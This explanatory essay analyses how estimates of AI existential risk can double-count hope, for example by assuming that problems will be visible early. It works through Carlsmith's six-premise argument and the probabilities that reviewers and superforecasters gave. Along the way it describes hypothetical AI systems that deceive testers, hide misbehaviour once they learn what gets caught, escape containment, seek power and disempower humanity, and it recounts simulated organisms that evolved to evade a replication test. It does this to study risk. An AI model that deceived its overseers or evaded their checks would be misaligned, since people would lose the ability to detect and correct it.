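# Counting the same hope twice in estimates of AI catastrophe: alignment difficulty and societal correction

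## How one piece of evidence can bear on two premises

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three such outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but lose all lasting influence over their civilisation's future. There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of such an event, so forecasters often break the path to catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities.

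Many of these estimates include a step about alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that fit what people want of them. A capable system with badly fitting goals might do better at almost anything it pursued if it had more resources, stayed switched on and escaped restrictions. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that capability alone does not make a system seek power, and that whether it does depends on the system and the constraints around it. A later step concerns how society responds if a system does seek power.

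The *alignment premise* is that people will build and use advanced AI systems whose goals lead them to seek power against human wishes. The *correction premise* is that, given such a failure, people and institutions do not contain or reverse it in time. Both premises describe bad outcomes, so a hopeful forecaster gives them low probabilities. Published arguments often use more premises (the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's has six), but the difficulty already arises with two.

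The same facts bear on both premises. Suppose AI systems improve slowly and their failures come to light while the systems are still weak. Engineers then have time to find out what goes wrong and fix it, which makes the alignment premise less likely. Governments and companies also get a reason to respond and practice in doing so, which makes the correction premise less likely. A forecaster who lowers both probabilities for these reasons may be right, or may have counted the same hope twice.

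### The chain rule

The chance that two things both happen is their *joint probability*, and the chain rule gives it. Write A for the alignment premise and C for the correction premise:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A)

The bar means "given". In words, the chance that alignment fails and nobody corrects the failure equals the chance that alignment fails, times the chance that nobody corrects it given that it has failed. The "given" matters because the first event can change the chance of the second. For example, the chance of drawing an ace from a pack of cards is 4 in 52, but if the first card is an ace, the chance that the second is also an ace is 3 in 51, because one ace has left the pack.

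The rule is exact, and it holds whether or not the two events influence each other. It does require *conditioning*, which means estimating the second probability as if we knew the first premise was true and had taken into account everything that follows from it. A forecaster can estimate the second probability on its own only if the events are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change our estimate of the other. Putting prevention and response under separate headings does not make them independent. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two in their framework but note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both.

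In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the rule correctly, estimating each layer of protection on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. They list four layers: science hits a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying us (alignment), or we reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They describe the challenges to the four layers as structurally independent, but grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder to both align and control.

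Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts the last of the four 50% figures. Much of the oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on other AI, and such oversight works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose half of the 50% chance that oversight holds depends on these methods. If alignment has failed, that half is gone, oversight has a 25% chance of holding, and the total rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. This is an increase of half, though Grossi understates it as roughly a third. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from spreading probability evenly over options, and when Grossi splits oversight three ways the total becomes 10.4%. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their 50% was conditional from the start and already allowed for the loss of AI helpers. But a forecaster can label an estimate as conditional on alignment failing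 and still choose a number that assumes alignment worked.

In Grossi's case, the failure of alignment breaks a tool that correction needs. A less obvious connection is that the failure can be a sign of what kind of world we are in, even when it breaks nothing.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, V stands for "failures are visible early" and has a probability of 0.5. If V holds, alignment fails with probability 0.2, and a failure goes uncorrected with probability 0.2. If V does not hold, so that dangerous behaviour stays hidden until systems are strong, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. V is a *shared factor*, a fact about the world that changes the probability of both premises.

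It helps to picture 100 equally likely futures.

| | Futures | Alignment fails | Nobody corrects the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures visible early (V) | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Failures not visible early | 50 | 30 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 26 |

Both premises are true in 26 of the 100 futures, so the joint probability is 0.26.

A forecaster who estimates the two premises separately gets an answer that is too low. Alignment fails with probability 0.2 or 0.6, each equally likely, which averages 0.4. A failure goes uncorrected with probability 0.2 or 0.8, which averages 0.5. The product is 0.20. The 0.4 is correct, but the 0.5 is too low because failures are more common in futures without early visibility. Alignment fails in 40 of the 100 futures, and only 10 of those 40 have early visibility, so the probability of V drops from 0.5 to 0.25 once alignment has failed. The probability that a failure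 goes uncorrected is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the product becomes 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26, as before.

A more optimistic forecaster expects the problems to be visible early and bases both estimates on that expectation. The forecaster puts the probability that alignment fails at 0.2, because people will see the problems coming, and the probability that society then fails to cope at 0.2, for the same reason. The product is 0.04, less than a sixth of the true figure. Each estimate sounds sensible alone, but in the second the forecaster still gives full weight to early visibility, even though alignment failure makes it less likely, since alignment fails three times as often in the futures where nobody sees the problems coming. This is *double-counted optimism*: lowering the probability of the correction premise for a hopeful reason without allowing for how far alignment failure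 would undermine that reason.

The problem remains even with strong confidence in V. If V has a probability of 0.95, the joint probability is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.48, or 0.062. The 5% chance that V is false contributes 0.024 of that, nearly two fifths of the total risk. An estimate that treats V as certain omits this contribution.

### The gap is a covariance

The distance between 0.20 and 0.26 follows a general rule. For each possible state of the world, let f be the chance that alignment fails there and u the chance that a failure there goes uncorrected. The joint probability is the average of f × u over all the states, weighted by how likely each state is. That average always splits into two parts:

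average of (f × u) = (average of f) × (average of u) + covariance of f and u

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over the states, of the product of the two quantities' differences from their own averages. With V, f is 0.2 below its average and u is 0.3 below, so the product is 0.06. Without V, both are above their averages by the same amounts, so the product is again 0.06. The covariance is therefore 0.06, which equals the amount the forecaster lost by multiplying averages.

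For a shared factor with two states, one of which has probability p, the covariance comes to p × (1 − p) × (the difference the factor makes to f) × (the difference it makes to u). Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6. The formula shows when the shortcut is harmless. If V is certain, or if it changes only one of the two risks, the covariance is zero and multiplying averages gives the right answer. If V pushes both risks in the same direction, the shortcut understates the joint probability. If it pushes them in opposite directions, making alignment failure likelier but correction easier, the shortcut overstates it. (Overstatement also has another source, the mirror error in which one discouraging reason counts at full strength against several requirements for survival.)

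Engineers worked this out decades ago for a similar problem in critical software. To make the software safer, they had separate teams write programs for the same task, hoping the programs would not fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the theory, which begins with a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. Some inputs are harder than others, and both programs tend to fail on the hard ones. They will therefore fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams never speak to each other and the failures are independent on any given input. If the first program fails on an unknown input, "it is probably a difficult demand", so the second is more likely to fail too. V falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for the same reason.

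The gap is much larger in the review's own invented example than in the one above. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0000336, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. The gap is this large because failures are rare overall and concentrated in a few hard inputs. The same could hold for estimates of AI risk. Multiplying averages underestimates the joint probability by the largest factor when a forecaster gives both premises low probabilities and the remaining worry about each comes from the same unlikely scenario.

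Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the equation to AI models that write code and AI models that check it. The chance that a flaw is introduced and then missed by the checker is the product of the two average failure rates, plus a covariance that is positive when a shared hidden difficulty makes both failures more likely. This setup is closer to AI risk than two programs running side by side, because in AI risk, too, the second step is a failure to catch what went wrong in the first.

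Experiments support the theory. Littlewood and colleagues describe the best known, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar test on programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. No comparable experiment is possible for a civilisation's response to misaligned AI, so nobody can measure the covariance that matters here, and the software results don't indicate its size. They do show that keeping teams apart doesn't guarantee that their failures will be independent.

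A calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much correlation between failures can matter. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then look for conditions that could defeat several alignment techniques at once, and list an extreme or sudden jump in AI capability as one candidate. Such a jump would also bear on both premises, because it would leave engineers less time to learn from weaker systems and governments less time to react.

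A second safeguard can still reduce risk when its failures are correlated with those of the first. In the Knight and Leveson data, systems that took the majority verdict of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, even though the programs' failures were correlated. In the V example, the possibility of correction lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.26. The forecaster who wrote 0.20 was right that society's response helps but overestimated how much.

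### Using the same evidence for both premises

A forecaster may still use one piece of evidence twice. Suppose a run of studies shows that dangerous tendencies do turn up in weak systems, and this good news raises V from 0.5 to 0.8.

| | V at 0.5 | V at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| V, given that alignment has failed | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Nobody corrects the failure, given that it has happened | 0.65 | 0.46 |
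| Joint probability | 0.26 | 0.128 |
| Product of the two averages | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The news rightly lowers the probability of both premises, and the joint probability falls by about half. Someone who let the news change only the first number, to avoid double counting, would multiply 0.28 by the old 0.65 and get 0.18, which is too high. A forecaster who updated both premises but didn't condition the second on the first would multiply 0.28 by 0.32, the new average probability that a failure goes uncorrected, and get 0.09. That understates the true risk by 30%, compared with 23% before the news. Early visibility now has a probability of 0.8, but only 0.57 in the futures where something needs correcting.

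Statisticians have debated a similar worry about using data twice when checking statistical models. *Rejoinder* (2008), a reply in that debate, says "we avoid double use of the data by conditioning". Computing both the average and the spread of one updated distribution does not use the data twice, because both describe the same distribution. Similarly, once the news has changed the probability of V, the chance of alignment failure and the chance that a failure goes uncorrected both follow from the same updated distribution.

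Updating the same belief twice on the same data, by contrast, is an error. *On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) contains a proof that the second use adds no information, so it should leave a person's probabilities unchanged. This mistake is easy to make when an argument comes in stages. The encouraging studies that moved the probability of V from 0.5 to 0.8 must have been four times as likely if V is true as if it is false. A forecaster might correctly condition on failure, putting V at 0.57 for the second premise, but then recall the studies and apply them again. That raises V to 0.84, lowers the chance that a failure goes uncorrected to 0.29, and gives a joint probability of 0.083, about a third below the correct 0.128.

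A forecaster's sources may also rest on the same evidence. If five commentators are hopeful about early visibility and all five have read the same study, they supply little more evidence than the study does. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) explains that when reports share a source of error, anyone who combines them as if they were independent overstates the evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists several experimental studies that found it in people's judgements. In the V example, it would make the 0.8 too high before the forecaster considered either premise, and even perfect conditioning afterwards would not correct the error.

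### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a broader complaint about multiplying probabilities. He used the term *multiple stage fallacy* for listing the stages that lead to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying until the outcome looks improbable. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5), while prediction markets put it at 74%.

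Yudkowsky names three things that go wrong:

1. People multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know better find it hard to update far enough on a success they have only imagined.
2. People overlook other routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages were never necessary.
3. People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

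Counting one hope for both premises is an example of the first component. If Trump has won four stages, the old picture of the voters was wrong, and correcting it raises his chances in the last two. Likewise, if alignment has failed, the old expectation that problems would be visible early was probably too optimistic. The second component is a real concern for AI forecasts, since people could do terrible harm with a perfectly obedient system, but such catastrophes fall outside the two premises. The third has little effect when only two numbers are multiplied.

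Yudkowsky advises never reasoning in stages, which goes further than his argument supports, because by the chain rule, correct conditional probabilities multiply to the correct answer. Arbital's later *Multiple stage fallacy* is more careful and calls the fallacy "purported". Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that a frozen body could one day be revived. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), replying that his probabilities had been conditional from the start. For instance, he had thought it unlikely that simulating a revived mind would prove too expensive, because a world that had come that far would very probably have cheap and powerful computers. He added that businesses routinely estimate sales step by step and do better than by guessing the total.

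Kaufman conceded that updating far enough is difficult, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The concession is serious for AI risk. The move from 0.5 to 0.25 takes one line of arithmetic once V is written down, but few people who think about AI have put numbers on V. They have a general sense that societies notice trouble and deal with it, and they must judge how strongly they would still believe this in a world where AI developers had already missed the trouble or failed to fix it.

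## Carlsmith's six premises and the three places where warnings lower the risk

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. The report breaks the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. Hope that warnings will help lowers three of these probabilities. Carlsmith put the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

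### The argument and its numbers

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having more power over people and resources. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but doesn't qualify because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

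By misaligned behaviour, Carlsmith means unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives, not from a lack of skill. An employee who gives a bad presentation lacks skill, while one who steals from the company has the wrong objectives. A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it never seeks power in misaligned ways in the situations it actually meets. This is less demanding than good behaviour in every possible situation, and people can help a system achieve it by limiting its abilities, watching it, and controlling where they use it. Practical alignment therefore depends partly on what people do around the system, which makes it harder to separate prevention from response.

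The one-word names in this table are not his.

| Premise | Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Difficulty | Practically aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
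| 4. Damage | Some systems in use seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. Their product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

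The difficulty premise is mostly about alignment, and the disempowerment premise is mostly about correction. The damage premise is about both, because it is true only if somebody deploys a misaligned system and people did not act on earlier, smaller failures.

### One hope in three places

Carlsmith gives the difficulty premise a probability of 40%, so he considers it more likely false than true. He thinks it will be very hard to build systems that would behave well in every possible situation, but he is much less sure that practical alignment will be very hard. Part of his hope is that ordinary testing will reveal many problems before release, which he expects unless systems actively and successfully deceive their testers. Regulation, lawsuits and public anger would then give developers good reasons to hold back a doubtful system. He adds that only systems with a particular pattern of incentives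 would try to deceive testers, and that people will probably be watching for such deception.

Carlsmith gives the damage premise a 35% chance of being false. His first reason is that he expects "a good number of warning shots" before any failure causes that much damage. A warning shot is a visible, containable failure of a weaker system that gives evidence about stronger ones. For example, a system might be caught lying to people, breaking out of a contained environment or obtaining resources without permission. If such warnings occur, the damage premise can be true only if people don't respond to them adequately. His other reasons are that the systems may have limited abilities or short time horizons, and that everyone involved will badly want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

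The disempowerment premise leaves room for hope because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humanity losing control for good. Carlsmith thinks people have a better chance of keeping the damage from escalating that far if AI capabilities are growing slowly. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and developers might change their safety standards. He mentions as precedents the nuclear accidents that helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and the general avoidance of human cloning. There would be less time for such responses if capabilities grew very fast.

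All three hopes depend on people finding problems while they can still fix them. However, a test before release, a contained failure after release and an emergency response to a disaster are different events, and each could prevent a catastrophe that the previous one did not. Carlsmith can therefore count all three, as long as he lowers the estimated chance of success for the later ones by the right amount, given that the earlier ones have failed.

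How much the later hopes should count depends on why the earlier ones failed. Carlsmith describes several ways people could end up using misaligned systems. If a system got through testing by deceiving the testers, it can probably hide its misbehaviour after release too, so there will be fewer warning shots. If developers knew about the danger and released the system anyway, for profit or to keep up with a competitor, there may be plenty of warnings, but the same pressures will weaken the response to them. The later hopes are strongest if the developers made an honest mistake, for instance because a system behaved well in testing but then met untested circumstances. In that case, warnings can still arrive, and people who want to act on them can still do so.

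Carlsmith gives a small example of the deceptive case, taken from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms could replicate. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to vary their behaviour at random, so some still got through. Carlsmith thinks good test results may reveal little about how an APS system would behave elsewhere, because it would have some understanding of what its testers wanted, whereas these organisms had none.

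### Why warnings may not be enough

Some people think that if AI progresses gradually, warning shots will alert the world and lead to an adequate response. Carlsmith, who quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel for this view, considers it too optimistic for three reasons.

1. Recognising a problem is not the same as solving it. Some apparent solutions only change the behaviour that people can see. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid lies that would get detected.
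2. Warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved, because a more capable system is better at predicting what people will notice. People may then wrongly conclude that they have fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems came from a lack of intelligence. The period of open misbehaviour could even be very short, since a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught.
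3. Some developers may carry on despite the warnings, because they think the risk is lower than others do or because they will accept more risk for profit or power. More cautious developers would then feel pressure to keep up. The comparison here is with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. He grants that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which would make it easier to respond.

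These reasons also make his three hopes likely to fail together. A system skilled at concealment would pass the tests and avoid producing warning shots. Competition between developers would weaken the response to small failures and could still weaken the response to a large one.

However, Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to measures that once seemed out of the question, such as a worldwide ban on certain systems. A society that ignored ten small warnings might still react to a trillion dollars of damage. To that extent, failure at one stage makes success at the next more likely, and a forecaster who assumed that all the hopes fail together would be too pessimistic.

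### Whether he counts the hope twice

On paper he does not, since he writes every premise as conditional on the ones before it. In places his reasoning is clearly conditional too. He says that, given strong incentives and difficult alignment, the chance of high-impact failures "goes up a lot", because people are then probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. He states that the damage premise requires an inadequate response to warnings. He calls the situation after the damage "dire", although he still gives humanity a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment from there.

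Carlsmith does not show how far he moved each number. For example, he gives no probability for the damage premise without the difficulty premise, so readers can't tell how large a change he meant by "a lot". He expects a good number of warning shots, but he doesn't explain how that expectation changes in a world where misaligned systems look safe enough to use, perhaps because they are deceiving people. His estimate for the disempowerment premise has a similar gap. Slow progress gives people more time to respond to warnings, so an inadequate response makes it more likely that progress was fast. It is unclear whether his 40% allows for this.

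Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky on the multiple stage fallacy and warns that his premises may "get treated as less correlated than they are". He also notes the opposite risk, that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

As a further check, Carlsmith built a rough model that sampled each premise's probability from a range. He concedes that the sampling missed some correlations, which is a serious limitation here. If a model draws each probability independently, taking more samples won't show how the probabilities are correlated.

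He avoided the crude form of double-counted optimism, but he may still have adjusted too little.

### The argument with three premises

In an appendix, Carlsmith repeats the argument with only three premises. He keeps 65% for feasibility and assigns 35% to difficulty and 20% to the claim that misaligned systems in use then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to about 5%. He lowers difficulty from the original 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives, and he thinks a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive without them.

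Replacing three premises with a single number could have been a good test for double counting. Warning shots and slow progress now lower only that number, so Carlsmith can't count the same hope once for damage and again for disempowerment. If he had done so before, the new number should be higher than the product of the three premises. It is lower, at 20% compared with 24.7% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). The missing assumption about incentives may explain part of the drop.

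But the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence, because Carlsmith did not arrive at the second set of numbers independently. He had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he doubted that the exercise did much to prevent bias. The shorter argument drops a requirement, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and should give a total at least as high. Its total of 4.6% is slightly below the longer argument's 5.1%, probably because of rounding. He also rewrote the premises in positive terms, as reasons why humanity will be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. For the six-premise version, he calculated the new probabilities by subtracting each of the original ones from 100%.

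People who had not built the argument could provide a better check. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought 5% was much too low, and Open Philanthropy collected other people's probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

### How much the correlation could matter

Invented numbers give an idea of the possible error. Suppose the 40% for difficulty, 65% for damage and 40% for disempowerment were averages over two equally likely worlds rather than fully conditional probabilities. Failures show early and people act on them in one world but not in the other.

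| | Good warnings | Poor warnings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Damage | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| All three true | 3.1% | 24.2% | 13.7% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10.4%, but the true chance that all three premises hold is 13.7%. Using the true figure raises the total for all six premises from 5.1% to 6.7%, or by almost a third.

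The difference arises because each bad outcome makes good warnings less likely. The probability of good warnings starts at 50%, falls to 31% if the difficulty premise is true, and falls to 22% if the damage premise is also true. A forecaster who conditioned correctly would therefore have put damage at 71% and disempowerment at 48%, instead of Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. A forecaster who assumed good warnings at every step would have used 25% for difficulty, 50% for damage and 25% for disempowerment, and reached a total of only 1.5%.

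The error is modest here because the three probabilities are moderate and don't differ very much between the world with good warnings and the world without them. If they were 10%, 40% and 10% with good warnings and 70%, 90% and 70% without them, the averages would be the same but the total would be 11%. So correlation alone could double the estimate, but only if the quality of warnings nearly determined the outcome.

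Carlsmith's uncertainty about the individual premises matters more. When he put in low and high values, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. If his original numbers were already fully conditional, the test requires no correction.

### The revision to more than 10%

When Carlsmith raised his estimate in May 2022, he gave a new total but no new numbers for the six premises. In a 2023 essay, he explained that he had realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance that APS systems would become possible by 2070. A total of 5% therefore implied that, if people developed such systems, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would survive them with its prospects intact (5 divided by 65 is just under 8%). He didn't expect to feel that confident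 when faced with machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion.

He illustrates the mistake with an invented example about GPT-6, then still a future model. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model will be "scary smart", and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. Someone who has not fully imagined the world in which the model is scary smart might write 20% instead of 50% and get 18% overall, despite using the right formula and labelling every number correctly. Someone could make the same mistake when estimating the risk in a world where tests and warnings have already failed, though the essay does not discuss that case.

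Expecting to be afraid is not always a reason to raise an estimate. Carlsmith points out that people with a phobia of flying know a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adjust their estimate in advance. He calls it a judgement call when to trust a future reaction, but he tends to trust his own about AI because he will have seen far more evidence by then.

He explained the total without identifying which premises he had underestimated. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible and changed nothing else, the total would have been 7.9%. Certainty about the incentives as well would have raised it only to 9.9%. His new total was above 10%, so he had very probably become less hopeful about at least one of the three premises in which warnings play a part.

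## What reviewers and superforecasters did with the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers of Carlsmith's draft for their own probabilities, and twelve of them let it publish their answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Most gave a number for each of the six premises, which shows where they expect things to go right.

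Leopold Aschenbrenner explained his numbers at length in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), as did Ben Garfinkel in his copy of the same form. The table compares their numbers with those of Carlsmith, the AI safety researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. The last column is the product of the other three.

| | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | All three |
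|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 64% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 28% |
| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 7% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 10% |

Aschenbrenner and the engineer reach similar totals in opposite ways. The engineer expects alignment to be hard but thinks warning shots and feedback from early failures will very probably prevent a trillion dollars of damage. If the damage happens anyway, the engineer sees little hope left. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's figures for difficulty and damage but is hopeful about what people will do afterwards.

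The engineer's row is an example of good conditioning by someone whose hope rests on warnings. A trillion dollars of damage means the warnings failed, so they can't do much to lower the probability of the next premise. As a result, the product depends almost entirely on the 10%. If that were 40%, the product would be 29%, about the same as Nanda's.

Kokotajlo objected that much of the optimism about AI risk depends on warning shots, or on things that go along with them, and that there are many ways we could fail to get suitable warnings. He also doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. His numbers rise along the row, as expected if each failure suggests that the next safeguard is weak too. Nanda thought the report should have treated warning shots as a separate variable. His own estimates show why, because they leave a 37% chance of avoiding the damage and a 36% chance of avoiding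 disempowerment after it, but we can't tell how much of either chance would remain without warnings.

### Reasons that appear under more than one premise

Aschenbrenner expects misaligned systems to emerge in a world full of other capable AI, including language models and specialised systems for cyber defence. People could use these to fight a rogue system or to work on alignment. He imagines a frightening warning shot that leads to a moratorium, during which narrower AI systems help find a solution. In his comments on alignment, he similarly suggests that very capable question-answering systems could help align the more dangerous planning ones. The same help from AI is therefore a reason for hope about both prevention and correction.

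He chose his numbers more carefully than this suggests. He left difficulty at 40% and damage at 65%, and lowered only disempowerment, from Carlsmith's 40% to 20%. But the 20% is conditional on alignment having proved hard, and Carlsmith presses this point in his margin replies. If nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones. Getting one misaligned system to fight another with results people are happy with requires much the same control that alignment would have provided.

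Narrow tools that don't plan or seek power would escape this objection. Carlsmith doubts they could compete with systems that do plan. Aschenbrenner thinks they could, especially since people control the supply of computer chips and could cut off or destroy data centres. To the extent that he is right, his optimism about correction holds even if alignment fails. A moratorium supports that optimism less, because it needs a system dangerous enough to frighten the whole world into stopping but too weak to defeat humanity. Carlsmith suspects few systems would fall in that range.

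Aschenbrenner also gave the catastrophe premise 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%, and one of his reasons was about conditioning. He argued that people would fight hard against an obviously hostile AI and probably win, so an AI that did take over would more likely be one whose goals were only slightly wrong, such as a system that maximised economic output and neglected opera. He was right to ask what a failure of correction would teach us, but the answer depends on why correction failed. Carlsmith thinks that in most such cases people would have wanted to stop the takeover and been unable to, in which case the failure would not be evidence that the AI's goals were only slightly wrong.

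Aschenbrenner's last two numbers, 20% for disempowerment and 50% for catastrophe, also overlap somewhat. He says the 20% mostly leaves out the mild cases, so those cases can't also be a reason to lower the catastrophe premise. He noticed the problem and remarked that he would have put catastrophe even lower if he had counted the mild cases under disempowerment. The 50% also rests partly on a different reason, that an AI might have better values than people do. At most, the overlap halves his total, because removing the catastrophe discount entirely would raise it from 0.5% to 1%.

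Garfinkel's optimism comes in early, at the premise that alignment is difficult, to which he gives a 15% probability. He argues that if developers consistently penalise violence and coercion while training something like a personal assistant, the system would have to make clumsy attempts at seizing power before it became competent at it. People would probably notice those attempts and penalise them. He makes an exception for a system that refines its plans internally, through simulations that people can't interpret, which is similar to Carlsmith's main worry.

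So if the difficulty premise turned out to be true despite Garfinkel's argument, hidden planning would be one of the more likely explanations, and people could expect fewer visible failures from then on. Yet his 50% for damage and 30% for disempowerment are both lower than Carlsmith's figures. He says little about either number, so he may have carried over a hope that had already failed or thought containment easier for other reasons. He found the two premises hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a laboratory leak or a bad economic policy, and each would imply a different kind of misalignment.

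### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them read the report and completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. These are their medians from May 2023.

| | Superforecasters | Carlsmith (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 80% | 65% |
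| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| Damage | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Overall | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They gave a 75% chance that misaligned systems would do less than a trillion dollars of damage, even if aligned systems were much harder to build than misaligned ones that are tempting to deploy. If the damage reached a trillion dollars, they gave a 95% chance that humanity would keep its power.

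The 75% could come from testing, regulation and ordinary caution. The next premise applies only if those have failed, so the 95% needs a different justification. One possible reason is that taking power permanently from nearly everyone on Earth is far harder than causing a costly disaster. That would still be true if early warnings had failed. A forecaster who reached 95% by thinking that governments deal with problems in time would be less justified, because in this scenario governments have just failed to do so. Either line of reasoning could have produced the medians.

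Poor conditioning cannot explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. The superforecasters' figures for difficulty, damage and disempowerment multiply to 0.7%. In the worst case, they conditioned on nothing, and each figure is a plain average over possible worlds. The true chance of all three premises could then be higher than 0.7%, but even with the strongest possible dependence between them, it could not exceed the smallest figure, 5%, which is about half of Carlsmith's 10.4%. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about how hard it is to contain a misaligned system.

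All six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median answer for the overall probability was 1%. This gap does not prove that the forecasters distrusted their own multiplication, because the medians for different questions can come from different people. The survey also described the multiple stage fallacy and asked forecasters directly whether their multiplied probability differed from the one they would have given without the stages.

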